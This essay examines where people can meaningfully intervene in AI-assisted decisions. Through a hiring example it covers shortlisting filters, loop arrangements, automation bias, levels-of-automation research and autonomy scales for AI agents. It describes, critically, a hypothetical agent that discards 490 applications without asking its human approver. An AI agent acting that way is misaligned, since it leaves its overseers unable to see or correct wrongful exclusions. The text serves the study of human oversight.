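# Where people should intervene in AI-assisted decisions, and what happens when a machine filters the options first

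## The stages of an assisted decision and where a person can act

In an AI-assisted decision, software does part of the work and a person formally makes the final choice. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, a judge sets bail with a risk score in the file, and a recruiter interviews people from a list that a program drew up. Organisations often present the person at the end as a safeguard, since they can refuse if the software errs. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that the more careful research rejects this reassurance, because a system can shift a person's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility even when that person formally makes the final decision. The person also can't choose an option that the software never passed on.

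Suppose an employer advertises one post and receives 500 applications. Software selects 10 of them, and a manager hires one person from those 10. The manager is the decider, the person who formally makes the final choice, and the 10 are the shortlist. The software eliminates the other 490 applicants before the manager reads any applications.

These numbers are invented, but real hiring is similar. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large American company where an opening drew about 200 applications on average. Human recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on a first reading of their résumés, and about 10% of the interviews that followed led to a hire. The recruiters probably read quickly, since the paper cites a study of software engineering recruitment in which the median time per résumé was 31 seconds. At that pace, 500 applications take a little over four hours,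 which is manageable for one opening but not for a hundred. So the fair comparison for a software filter is usually a hurried recruiter, who also rejects good applicants.

### Nine stages

Upturn (2018), an American non-profit that studies technology and equity, described hiring as a series of smaller decisions, with software playing a different part in each. In slides for an Illinois task force, Upturn (2021) added that hiring tools often automate rejections but rarely automate the decision to hire. Other assisted decisions have a similar structure. The decision pipeline is the sequence of steps from gathering information to acting. A person, a machine or both carry out each step. Somebody has to set the criteria before the pipeline starts, and somebody may review the results after it ends.

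| Stage | In the example | What a person could change there |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | The employer defines a good applicant, by written rules or by choosing which past hires the software learns from | The standard that all 500 applicants face |
| Gathering information | A website collects CVs, answers and test results | Which evidence counts, and whom the advertisement reaches |
| Filtering | Software removes 490 applications | The cut-off, or the fate of single files among the 490 |
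| Ranking | Software puts the remaining 10 in order | The order of reading |
| Summarising | Software condenses each CV to a paragraph | Whether to open the original |
| Recommending | Software marks one applicant as the best match | Whether to follow the suggestion |
| Choosing | The manager settles on one of the 10 | The choice among the 10, or a refusal of them all |
| Acting | The offer and the rejections go out | Whether to hold them back |
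| Reviewing | The employer looks at how the hire turned out | The next round, and perhaps a wrong rejection |

Ranking can come before filtering, as when software scores all 500 applicants and then cuts the list at a threshold.

The stages at the top of the table can matter more than anything the manager does near the bottom. Li and colleagues tested two screening algorithms on the same company's records. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other also used that prediction but gave extra credit to applicants about whom the data revealed less. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the recruiters had actually chosen to interview. Their share would have fallen to 4.2% under the first algorithm and risen to 24.3% under the second. A manager looking at either shortlist would have seen plausible candidates and could not have told which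 algorithm had picked them.

### What the decider can still see and still choose

In *Visibility Allocation Systems*, Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) proposed that name for software that determines which data a human user sees. Examples include search engines, social media feeds, the filters on shopping sites and the automatic screening of CVs. Each takes a set of alternatives, selects some of them and arranges the selection for a user. The framework is useful here because it defines the component tools by their inputs and outputs.

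In that framework, a filter applies yes-or-no tests and returns every alternative that passes. A sorting tool gives each alternative a value and returns the whole set in a new order. Most other tools combine the two operations. A search engine, for example, retrieves the documents that match a query, then ranks them.

The manager can still find an applicant ranked 400th, though with difficulty, but people at later stages normally don't see applicants removed by a filter. Wrongful exclusion happens when a filter removes an option or case that should have reached the decider. If the best of the 500 applicants is among the 490 removed, the manager cannot recover that person by reviewing the remaining 10 more carefully.

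In practice, a ranking can become a filter when the reader runs out of time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in *Meaningful human involvement*. Software marks candidates green, amber or red, and the manager concentrates on the greens, reviews some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions, even though a person clicked to make each one. A more patient manager could still have read the red files, but a hard threshold removes that possibility. The ICO warns jobseekers in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that a low score may mean rejection before any human recruiter can review the application.

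A summary keeps all the options but leaves out facts about them. The manager still has 10 people to choose from, but may not learn that one of them spent the missing two years caring for a parent. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that reveals only some features of a case. If the decider takes each revealed fact at face value, simple rules for choosing the facts do nearly as well as the best possible ones. If the decider also considers why the algorithm showed those facts, the best rules are more complicated and may confuse people who take the facts at face value. A manager who sees references mentioned for one applicant but not another has to guess whether the second has none or the software left them out as unremarkable.

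Summaries can also add false information, whereas filters only remove applicants and rankings only reorder them. Ionescu and colleagues point out that language models can produce text that isn't in the original documents. For example, a summary could list a qualification that the applicant never had. A reviewer can catch this by opening the CV, if they still have access to it.

A recommendation is a machine's suggestion of one answer, which the decider may reject. It is the easiest of the four to undo, because a manager who dislikes the suggested applicant still has nine others to choose from. Software can also suggest several names and leave the whole pool open. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has done this since 2023. Its recruiters first see a list of recommended candidates for a vacancy. Whether or not they use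 it, they can search a database of more than 180,000 CVs with keywords and filters that they set and can loosen. Across 58,765 vacancies, they viewed about 106 CVs and contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

Kaya and Bogers found the fairest balance between men and women where recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. The recruiters chose which vacancies to use the recommendations for, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the result. Still, the study shows a large recruitment firm using a system in which recruiters can turn down the machine's suggestions without any candidate losing their chance.

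### In the loop and on the loop

Human involvement is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can stop it. Kaya and Bogers also describe a human out of the loop, which suits tasks such as collision detection, where people react too slowly to help. Engineers use finer distinctions, such as a scale of ten levels, and the law has its own tests for when human involvement counts.

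Each arrangement has a typical weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring from on the loop depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. The book adds a position over the loop, in which people set objectives and review overall performance but discover harm to individuals late.

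These labels fit a single stage better than a whole system. In the hiring example, no offer goes out until the manager acts, so the manager is in the loop for the hire. If the software sends 490 rejections by itself, nobody is in the loop for those. An employer could say the whole process has a human in the loop, but this would be true for only one applicant in fifty. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition of "human in the loop", which requires only human input "at some level", and calls it too vague to mean anything in practice.

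Regulators have found the same unevenness among real employers. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke with more than 30 volunteer employers and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. In the same process, a manager might give a successful candidate's answers full attention while another candidate was rejected on a low score alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists as a common mistake the belief that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it.

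### Errors of the person and errors of the filter

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* applies to hiring, separates two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a manager hires the recommended applicant although the CV shows that a required licence has expired. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when software that usually flags doubtful qualifications overlooks a false diploma and a manager who has stopped checking misses it too.

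In both cases the manager had the means to get it right. Training, more time or a better screen layout might help. Wrongful exclusion is different because even an alert, sceptical and thorough manager can get it wrong. The two kinds of error can also occur together, as when a manager assumes that none of the 490 was worth a look because the software passed none of them on.

### Formal and real authority

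Economists studied this problem long before employers used software to screen applicants. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over the board but barely influence it. The top executives who dominate the board, in turn, often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects.

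In their model a principal has the right to choose among several projects and an agent investigates them. With probability *E* the principal learns what every project is worth and takes the best one, which yields a profit *B*. Otherwise she depends on the agent, who is informed with probability *e* and proposes the project that he likes best. That project is worth only a fraction *α* of *B* to her on average, where *α* measures how well their interests agree. Leaving aside the effort she spends on learning, the principal can expect

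*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*.

The agent has real authority when he is informed and the manager is not. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, where *E* is the probability that the manager is informed and *e* is the probability that the agent is. If a busy manager is informed one time in ten and the agent nine times in ten, the agent effectively decides 81% of cases, although the manager could overrule him in all of them.

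In this model, it is sensible for the principal to approve the proposals unread, because some projects are so bad that she would expect to do worse by choosing one herself without information. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift real authority towards the agent, and both are common reasons for buying screening software. A manager who makes sensible use of scarce time can therefore lose control of a decision without any automation bias.

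Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI. The vendor builds priorities into the software that the employer may not share and cannot easily inspect. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Park's experiments measured how far language models would change their recommendations under pressure. Park did not observe managers, so for human decisions the argument remains an inference from theory.

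A shortlist also restricts the manager more than the agent restricts the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. Once informed, their principal knows about all the projects and can choose one that the agent never mentioned. The manager who studies 10 files all weekend still learns nothing more about the other 490. Studying the options more carefully at the final stage lets the manager regain authority when the machine only recommends, but not when it filters and keeps the rest of the pool out of sight.

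### Five answers

There are five main proposals for where the human effort should go, and each has a good reason behind it.

- A person keeps the last word. The EDPS regards the time just before an output takes effect as the critical window, because a person can still prevent the harm.
- People control the criteria and the setting of options. Whoever decides what reaches the shortlist limits every choice that comes after.
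- Machines take the clear cases and people take the hard ones. This spends scarce attention where it is most useful, for example on a welfare claim with conflicting income records, though the EDPS warns that systems are often poor judges of their own limits.
- Institutions audit the system in place of case-by-case checks. An auditor can look at the people whom the manager never sees: the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling, say, 10% of decision logs, negative outcomes included, which in the example would mean about 49 of the rejected files.
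- The machine decides alone where it is more accurate. Li and colleagues estimated that 32% and 27% of the applicants picked by their two algorithms would have ended up hired, against 10% of those whom the recruiters picked, and *Humanwashing* cites a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The hiring figures share a limitation with most evidence on filters. The company learned how applicants fared only if it interviewed them, which is known as the selective labels problem, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the prospects of the rest from similar people who were interviewed. They also measured whether an applicant was good by whether the company went on to hire that person, which depended on the judgment of human interviewers.

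## Levels of automation in design frameworks and simulator tests

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, published a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. It runs from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. A level of automation is a position on a scale like this one, for a single function or for a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a widely used restatement of the ten levels.

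| Level | What the computer does | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager reads 500 applications |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The software lists all 500 applicants |
| 3 | "Narrows the selection down to a few" | The software passes on 10 |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The software marks one applicant as the best |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The offer goes out when the manager clicks |
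| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The offer goes out on Friday unless the manager objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The manager receives a copy of the offer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The manager can look up who got the job |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports only unusual hires |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | A new colleague arrives on Monday |

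At level 5 the system acts only if the manager approves (in the loop), and at level 6 it acts unless the manager vetoes the action in time (on the loop). From level 7 upwards, the manager hears about the action afterwards, if at all.

### Four functions with separate levels

One number describes most systems badly. A hospital computer may work out a diagnosis without any help and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four functions and let each have its own level:

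- Information acquisition is the sensing and collecting of data.
- Information analysis combines the data into an assessment or a prediction.
- Decision selection is the choice among the possible actions.
- Action implementation carries out the choice.

The employer's software performs part of all four functions. Collecting the CVs and test results is information acquisition, and scoring each applicant and condensing each CV to a paragraph is information analysis. Marking one applicant as the best match is decision selection at level 4, and sending the offer after the manager's click is action implementation at level 5. For the 490 rejected applicants, the level is at least 7 throughout, because the software collects their data, scores them, decides against them and sends the rejections. It is probably 8 if the manager could look up the rejections but never does.

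Within information acquisition, Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish highlighting, which marks some items and leaves the raw data visible around them, from filtering, which shows the person only selected items and may hide the raw data. They expected the two to affect people's performance differently. If software highlights 10 names in a list of 500, a manager who finds those 10 disappointing can look through the rest, but if it shows only the 10, the manager may not realise there were others.

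The software's removal of the 490 could count as information acquisition, if applications are treated as information to filter, or as decision selection at level 3, if applicants are treated as options to narrow down. The label matters because the framework allows more automation in the early functions than in the late ones. An employer could describe the filter as a data-handling step and leave the manager in full charge of "the decision", even though the software has already done most of the deciding.

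### The design procedure

The abstract of the 2000 paper explains why the choice of function and level needs care: automation doesn't simply replace human activity but changes it. The authors proposed a procedure that a designer goes through several times. The designer chooses a function to automate and a provisional level for it, then asks what this would do to the people involved. There are four tests:

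- Mental workload: does the automation lighten the work, or does it add new work such as monitoring and data entry?
- Situation awareness: do people still understand what is going on and what is likely to happen next?
- Complacency: will people stop checking a machine that is usually right?
- Skill loss: will people still be able to do the task after years of not doing it?

If the answers are bad, the designer changes the level and starts again. If they are good, the designer then asks how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

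Suppose the employer proposes level 3 for its filter. The software does well on the workload test, because the manager reads only 10 files and saves about four hours at a hurried recruiter's pace. It does poorly on the awareness test, because a manager who has seen only 10 files can't tell whether the field was strong or weak, or whether the 10 share some trait that the other 490 lack. The manager is also likely to become complacent after a few good shortlists. Loss of skill is a slower problem, since recruiters who read only polished applications get little practice in recognising a good candidate with an odd CV.

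The questions about reliability and the consequences of errors are harder to answer. To judge a filter's reliability, the employer would need to know how many good applicants it drops, but the employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed (the selective labels problem). The two possible errors also affect different people. A bad hire affects the employer, who can see the problem, whereas a wrongly excluded applicant loses a job and the employer loses a good colleague without knowing it. An honest designer would have to leave these questions unanswered, and an employer in a hurry may take the missing answers to mean that the filter does no harm.

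The procedure gives an upper limit on the level of automation, so a designer who arrives at level 4 may also use level 3, 2 or 1. Parasuraman and colleagues accept high automation for gathering and analysing information if the system is reliable, and for making decisions if little is at stake. For risky decisions, they want a level low enough that the person still makes the choice.

### The order of levels 3 and 4

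That last step is a problem for anyone who uses the scale to protect human control. At level 3, the manager can choose only among the 10 shortlisted applicants. At level 4, the software suggests one applicant, but the manager can pick another, and if the whole pool stays open, there are 499 others to choose from. The scale still ranks level 3 as less automated, so a rule that allows automation up to level 4 also allows the filter without further review.

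The order is defensible because the scale measures how much of the thinking the computer does, and picking out one applicant requires the computer to do more than picking out 10. The order may also fit how people behave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best applicant is in the software's top 10 for 80% of vacancies and ranked first for 30%. A manager who reads the shortlist and judges perfectly will hire the best applicant 80% of the time, compared with 30% for one who always accepts the software's first choice without reading the applications. If managers tend to accept suggestions, as experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect, a shortlist that makes them compare 10 people could work better than an open pool with one applicant highlighted.

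But 80% is the most that any manager can achieve at level 3, however careful. A careful manager can do better at level 4, because the remaining applicants are still available. The scale measures how far the computer has gone towards an answer, but it would take a second measurement to show how many answers the person can still reach. Even at level 4, the manager's choice is restricted if the suggested applicant comes from a list that the software has already cut to 10.

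The 1978 scheme did not make this distinction. As Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe it in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, its levels came from dividing up the functions "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells", none of which covers removing options.

Kaber and Endsley's own scale deals with shortlists better. They designed it for work such as air traffic control and manufacturing, where an operator has to attend to several goals in little time. It assigns four roles to the human, the computer or both: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. The human monitors alone at level 1, shares monitoring with the computer from level 2 to level 9, and leaves it to the computer at level 10. The other three roles vary as follows.

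| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer |
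| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A manager who must choose from a fixed shortlist is working at level 7, "rigid system". If the manager could add names, the arrangement would be level 5, "decision support". The scale therefore rates the closed list as more automated than the open one, as someone concerned about the manager's freedom would.

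### Thirty students and a screen of moving boxes

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment on the ten levels in that table. The 1997 paper appears to be an earlier report of the same study. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes drift towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for those that got through. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so a person or the computer had to decide the order in which to attack them.

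Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at unpredictable moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening on it, to measure situation awareness.

Students got the most help from a computer that carried out their choices. They dealt with more boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plans themselves, than when they worked by hand. Performance was significantly worse when human and computer generated options together than when either generated them alone. Kaber and Endsley thought the planning role might have overloaded the students.

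A second measure, the number of boxes that slipped through, complicates this finding. It was highest under manual control and lowest at levels 7 and 8, and level 8 involves joint planning. Students working with the computer's plans addressed fewer boxes at some levels but also overlooked fewer. Whether joint planning failed therefore depends on whether one counts the work done or the work missed. In hiring, an employer would normally count only the work done.

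Levels 7 and 9 differ only in who selects from the options the computer generates, with the human selecting at level 7 and the computer at level 9. Kaber and Endsley found no significant difference in performance between the two levels. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from human selection, but the result still weakens the case that a final human choice makes a system better.

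At the levels where students no longer had to select boxes alone, they also had a better understanding of which boxes mattered and what they had completed. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the students having more time to look at the screen. But when the automation failed, students who had queued boxes in advance, at levels 3 and 8, were slower to regain control and got less done afterwards, probably because they were thinking about future boxes at the time.

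The task was much simpler than hiring, and it favoured the computer because the boxes stayed visible whatever options the computer offered. A student at level 7 could see a neglected box approaching, even if the list of actions was fixed. The manager has no such view of the 490 applicants. The experiment therefore tested the effect of limiting people's choices while they could still see the consequences.

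Students who had to combine two plans while boxes moved were also under more time pressure than a recruiter with a week to fill a vacancy. The losses from joint planning in a ten-minute game may therefore be weak evidence about work like that of the Danish recruiters in Kaya and Bogers's study, who added their own searches to the machine's list.

### Keeping the last step for a pilot

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested a division of labour closer to one in which a human makes the final decision. Participants flew a simulated aircraft under manual control, partial automation or full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Tracking error was higher under manual control than in either automated condition, and also differed between the two automated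 conditions. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The study concludes that pilots should keep control of the final release because performance is better that way.

This supports giving the last step to pilots who would otherwise have nothing to do, but it doesn't establish that they would catch a mistake in the first step. If the computer identifies the wrong target, the pilot still sees a clean, well-tracked target, and neither tracking error nor response time measures whether the pilot would notice the mistake. To catch it, the pilot would need independent evidence of what the target is.

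### The lumberjack effect

Single experiments of this size disagree with each other, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They tested what they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the automation works, and worsen performance when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that guides surgeons during an operation. The more the system does, the faster and more accurately the surgeons should work while it works, and the more trouble they should have when it fails.

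The 18 experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers could not simply average the results. Instead, they ordered the versions of each system from least to most automated. They counted automating a later function as more automation than automating an earlier one, and a higher level within a function as more than a lower one. They then ranked the results of each experiment, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They used Kendall's tau to measure the correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if every step up in automation improved the result, −1 if every step worsened it, and 0 if there was no pattern.

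Routine performance improved with more automation, with an average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments. Performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over got worse with more automation, with an average tau of −0.34 across nine experiments. Situation awareness also fell, with an average tau of −0.29 across 11 experiments. These averages cover a mixed set of experiments, several of which showed no effect.

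The pattern was sharper in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation of decisions. The tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and dropped to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that the critical boundary lies between information analysis and decision selection. If an organisation worries about failures, people should keep some part in selecting and implementing actions. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on little evidence.

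That boundary also gives a shortlisting employer little guidance. If removing the 490 applicants counts as handling information, the filter falls on the safe side. The breakdowns in the meta-analysis were also mostly different from the employer's problem. Participants who took over by hand knew that the automation had stopped, but a filter that drops the best applicant still produces a list of 10, so nobody knows there is a problem. The meta-analysis counted missed problems and wrong advice as signs of poor awareness, which is closer to the employer's problem, but the evidence for this was weaker.

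### Do the levels predict anything in real workplaces?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of these experiments had tested students on simple tasks. Only four of the 18 used other participants, and their results differed. With more automation, airline pilots performed better and air traffic controllers performed the same. One study of military personnel found no effect, and another found worse routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that removing these four studies would probably make the lumberjack effect look stronger, because it describes tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

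They also reported that several airlines started with strict definitions of levels for flying with automation and later dropped them. The airlines had found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

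The two researchers then tested professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with software that did varying amounts of the work. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected changes in workload and in performance after failures didn't appear.

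Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a valve failure in the plant, while the software supporting the crews kept working. Better software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures. It measured awareness by which readings crews considered important, but a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed real differences, and the crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased.

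Most of this reply is convincing as criticism of one experiment, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work settings. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the broken valve with a wider account of failure. Automation often works as designed but acts on wrong information, as when a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Hiring software can fail in the same way. If a program misreads an unusual CV layout and misses the applicant's degree, a filter that requires one will reject the applicant even though it is working as designed.

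Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, confirmed some of the earlier laboratory findings in a more realistic setting, using expert participants, a complex simulation and three levels of automation that could exist in practice. The evidence from experts is limited and mixed.

David Kaber, whose scale the students tested, opened the 2018 journal issue in which Jamieson and Skraaning made their objections. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue was about whether research methods had fallen behind the machines companies were already building. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber still defended the levels as handy and as the best researchers could offer designers until there was a replacement. Kaber also pointed out that the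 car industry had adopted levels of driving automation, and wanted finer-grained models that accounted for teamwork and trust.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of an alternative is a poor reason to keep a theory that predicts badly. The two sides may want to use the levels for different purposes. A scale can be a convenient way to describe who does what without predicting how well people will do it. An auditor can quickly see from "Level 3" that the software removes options, but the employer couldn't use even a refined scale to predict how many good applicants the software will remove, because that depends on the software and the applicants.

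### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed a replacement for levels of automation in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools*, in the same 2018 issue. They argue that levels lead designers to assign each task to either a person or a machine, even though the two depend on each other throughout a job. In their method, the designer breaks a job into small tasks and asks who can do each one, who could help, and what each party would need to know about the other for the help to work. The resulting requirements are that people must be able to observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do, and direct it.

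Applying the method to the 500 applications means asking whether the manager could see which criterion removed the most applicants, predict that a two-year gap on a CV would count against somebody, and tell the software to ignore gaps and run the filter again. Under the ten levels, a filter that the manager can inspect and rerun has the same number as one that the manager can't, although this difference may matter more than the one between level 3 and level 4.

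The weakness of this approach is that a designer must go through every task in detail, thinking about both parties, and the result applies to only one system. Jamieson and Skraaning, who reject the levels, also warn against building a new theory around a single idea such as teamwork.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long worked on user interfaces, disputes the assumption that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes, so a system can be high in both. A modern camera sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, previews it and retakes it if it is poor. The ten levels cannot represent this combination, because each higher level takes some control from the person.

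The Danish job portal's search tool would do well on both axes of Shneiderman's chart. The fixed shortlist is harder to place because the manager has full control over the last choice but none over the filter, and a single point would average the two. Like the loop labels, the chart works better for one stage at a time.

### Human involvement as a computation

Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and colleagues (2025) take a more mathematical approach in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can put questions to an outside source and use the answers without knowing how the source arrived at them. In their work, the outside source is the human.

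The paper distinguishes three arrangements. In the simplest, a human watches the program but has no effect on its result. In the next, which computer scientists call a many-one reduction, the program turns the whole case into one question, and the human's answer is the result. In the most complex, a Turing reduction, the program can ask the human several questions, use each answer in its further work, and choose later questions based on earlier answers.

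The manager's choice from the shortlist resembles the many-one reduction. The software turns 500 applications into one question, "Which of these 10?", and treats the answer as final. If the shortlist is bad, even the best choice from it can't fix that. If the manager could reply "None of them, show me people without a degree" and the software searched again, the arrangement would be closer to a Turing reduction. Both versions have a human in the loop, with the same manager making the final choice.

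Chiodo, Müller and colleagues argue that richer interaction brings an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining technically how the AI contributed. They also list ways in which such arrangements fail, many of them outside the control of the human involved, and warn against making that person a scapegoat. Their categories describe the flow of questions and answers, but theorems about oracles can't establish whether a manager with the right to ask again would ever do so.

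### Autonomy scales for AI agents

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps, have brought automation scales back into use. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), lists six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The paper treats autonomy as separate from ability, so a very capable system can still serve as just a tool.

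Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice when the agent asks. The agent calls on an approver only at risky or difficult steps. An observer can watch and use an emergency stop. They also regard autonomy as the designers' decision, however capable the model is.

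In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face instead define levels by how much the model determines the program's control flow, meaning which step runs next. The levels range from a model whose output has no influence on the control flow to one that writes and runs new code on its own. They argue that risks to people grow with each transfer of control and that developers should stop short of the highest level.

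Suppose the employer gives the whole vacancy to an agent and makes the manager an approver. The agent advertises the post, reads 500 applications, writes to a few people, and asks for approval before it sends an offer. Sending an offer is clearly risky, but discarding an application looks like routine reading, so the agent may do it 490 times without asking. This arrangement can still count as closely supervised on a scale based on when the agent consults the user. To find wrongful exclusions, the manager would have to ask about decisions the agent had considered too minor to report.

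These scales are also newer than most of the evidence about how people behave under automation. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (Pak et al., 2026) points out that researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained operators in narrow domains. Generative AI reaches untrained people who use it for almost any mental task. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effect would persist, grow or change form under those conditions.

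## Mathematical models of a machine that shortlists and a person who chooses

Two things have to happen before a manager can hire the best applicant from a shortlist. The software has to pass that applicant on, and the manager has to recognise them:

P(best chosen) = P(best on the shortlist) × P(best chosen, if on the shortlist).

The last term can't exceed 1, so the decider picks the best option no more often than the filter lets it through. In the earlier example, the best applicant reached the shortlist for 80% of vacancies, so the manager could choose the best applicant for at most 80% of them. Each extra filter lowers this limit. If a recruitment agency screens applicants before the software does and lets the best one through 90% of the time, the limit drops to 72%.

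Shortening the list makes it less likely to contain the best applicant, but it also leaves fewer wrong people to choose. The bound is 100% for a manager who reads all 500 files, but that manager may still choose badly, so the bound doesn't show that filters do harm.

### Two imperfect orderings

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, asked which shortlist length gives the best chance of selecting the best item. In their model, a machine ranks *n* items and shows the top *k* to a person, who picks the one they rank highest. Both rankings contain random errors, and the person can't choose an item the machine left out. With *k* = 1 the machine effectively decides alone, and with *k* = *n* the person does.

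They mainly model the errors with the Mallows model, a standard way of assigning probabilities to orderings. Each inversion, or pair of items in the wrong order, multiplies an ordering's probability by *q* = e^−φ, where φ measures accuracy. The ordering is almost always right when *q* is close to 0 and almost random when *q* is close to 1.

In this example, there are three applicants, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, and the machine and the manager both have *q* = 0.5. Dividing each weight below by their sum, 2.625, gives the probabilities.

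| Ordering | Inversions | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

Either party alone picks A when A comes first, which has probability 0.381 + 0.190 = 0.571.

Now let the machine show two applicants and drop the one it ranks last. It drops C with probability 0.571, B with probability 0.286 and A with probability 0.143, so the ceiling is 0.857. If C is gone, the manager has to prefer A to B, which happens in three of the six orderings, with a total probability of 0.667. If B is gone, the manager has to prefer A to C, which is easier and has probability 0.762. If the two orderings are independent, the pair picks A with probability

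0.571 × 0.667 + 0.286 × 0.762 = 0.599.

Although the person and the machine are equally accurate, they do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity.

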